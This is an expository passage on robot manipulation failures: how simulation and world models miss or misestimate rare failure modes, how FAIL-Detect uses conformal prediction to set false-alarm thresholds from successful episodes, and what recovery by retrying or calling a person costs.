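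Contact is hard to simulate because small errors can reverse the outcome. Suppose a gripper squeezes a one-kilogram object between two fingers, each with a force of 10 newtons. If the arm moves slowly, the grip holds as long as

2 × μ × 10 ≥ 9.8

where μ is the friction coefficient and 9.8 newtons is the object's weight. The object falls if μ is below 0.49. A simulator that sets μ to 0.50 when the true value is 0.48 will show a successful lift of an object that a real robot would drop.

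Such errors can greatly distort the rates of rare failures. Suppose friction varies between objects, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.035. The gripper then drops about one object in 1,200. If the simulator uses a mean of 0.57, which is 5% too low, the simulated gripper drops about one in 90, or 13 times as many.

The simulator would still correctly show that heavy, slippery objects can fall. Simulation can therefore reveal that a failure mode exists, even when it poorly estimates how often the mode occurs. But it may also omit a mode entirely. For example, the suction joints in *ROBOGATE* are rigid, so they cannot leak however many episodes the simulator runs.

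World models learn contact from video instead of calculating forces, but they make physical errors too. Pacaud and colleagues chose not to alter their real recordings with image-editing models, which they considered physically unreliable. Reviewers and software removed about 10% of the clips in FailureGen's industrial task and 11% in its other experiments, compared with 41.9% in Dream2Fix. These percentages come from different models and standards, so they don't show which method is more realistic. A clip can also look convincing but show the wrong outcome.

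### Whether simulated failures reach the tail

Pacaud and colleagues checked whether their scripted failures resembled those of a real policy. They ran a policy on 92 tasks in the RLBench simulator and sorted three failures per task by type, by hand. The proportions of each type were similar to those among the scripted failures.

That sample contained 276 failures. If they had been drawn at random, the chance of missing a mode that caused 0.5% of all failures would have been about 25% (0.995²⁷⁶). Each of the bag robot's 500 rarest modes causes only 0.1% of its drops, so a random sample of 276 drops would miss about 380 of them. The comparison also used broad categories, which can hide differences between modes. The policy and the scripts ran in the same simulator, so any failure it could not produce would have been missing from both sets.

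In most of these methods, the range of failures depends on what people already know or have recorded. Guardian uses a list of failure types. Li and colleagues chose the four types in Dream2Fix partly because current world models can reproduce them reliably. FailureGen needs a recorded failure, and StressDream needs a description of one. All of these methods can add examples of known failure types, but there is little reason to expect them to produce new types.

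A policy running freely in a simulator can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance. Suppose engineers vary five conditions, such as the object's position and the lighting, with ten possible values each. That gives 100,000 combinations, which 1,000 simulated robots could try in 100 minutes at one minute per trial. If many rare failures come from unusual combinations of ordinary conditions, simulation could reveal a large share of rare failures before deployment.

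Simulating failures works only for conditions that engineers have thought to vary and that the simulator represents well enough. To simulate worn rubber, engineers would first have to realise that the wear matters, then measure how it affects the seal. Deployment failures can reveal such omissions. After one real drop, engineers could add the wear to the simulator and test it with thousands of simulated bags.

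### Alarms learned from successes alone

A failure detector can avoid having to list failures by learning only from successful episodes. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such detector, FAIL-Detect, which turns the policy's inputs and outputs into a running score of how unfamiliar the situation is. The score can come from a network that estimates how common such inputs and outputs are in successful episodes. The researchers report that FAIL-Detect found failures faster and more accurately than existing detectors.

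The detector also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. FAIL-Detect uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from past examples. In the simplest version, engineers set aside n successful episodes that they did not use for training and note the highest score in each. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and choose the acceptable chance α of a false alarm in a successful episode. The threshold is then the score in position

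k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 successes and α at 5%, k is 95. If a new success comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

This guarantee does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, and it requires no examples of failure. It does assume that the new episode and the calibration episodes are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. A new product, a shifted camera or an updated policy can break that assumption. If a technician knocks the camera, for example, every episode might look unfamiliar and set off the alarm. Engineers would then have to collect new successes and recalculate the threshold.

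Reliable policies make calibration easier because they produce many successes. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 successful episodes, engineers need at least 999 calibration episodes. A robot that completes one a minute would supply them in less than 17 hours.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. A detector catches a failure only if its score rises early enough for a person or system to react. A worn suction cup that looks new may give no warning until the bag falls.

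A policy can also be confident when it fails. Ahmed and Begum tested a detector that raised an alarm when five separately trained copies of a policy disagreed about what to do. Its AUC was 0.525, barely better than guessing. The copies tended to choose the same wrong action, so disagreement was a poor sign of failure. This was one method on one task, but it shows why an unfamiliarity score cannot guarantee that a detector will catch every failure.

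Even so, a detector of this kind can respond to failures that nobody has seen or imagined, if they look unusual. The other methods in this section can seldom do this. Requiring two warning signs, such as an unfamiliar image and erratic commands, might reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss failures that show only one.

### After the alarm

An alarm does not improve the policy, so the robot also needs a way to avoid the failure, such as stopping safely, trying again or calling a person.

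Pacaud and colleagues had the robot plan again or repeat a step, up to three times, when Guardian judged that the step had failed. In simulation, the average success rate rose from 45% to 54%. On a real arm under normal conditions, successes rose from 34 to 44 out of 60. When a person moved objects or swapped them for the wrong ones during the task, successes rose from 9 to 38 out of 60.

When the detector was the same vision-language model before its training on failures, the robot succeeded in only 28 of 60 normal trials, fewer than with no detector. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. A false alarm can make a robot repeat a step it has already completed and spoil the result.

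Retrying works when the robot has failed to pick up a cup, but not when a bottle has already broken. Correctly detecting a failure achieves little if the alarm comes too late or the robot has no safe alternative.

Calling a person is more flexible, but it can take a lot of staff time. A hundred robots that each complete an episode every minute would run 144,000 episodes a day. If they failed once in 1,000 episodes, and a detector caught every failure and raised as many false alarms, people would receive 288 alarms a day. Handling them at five minutes each would take 24 hours of work. The same failure modes would keep setting off alarms until engineers changed the policy, the hardware or the working conditions.
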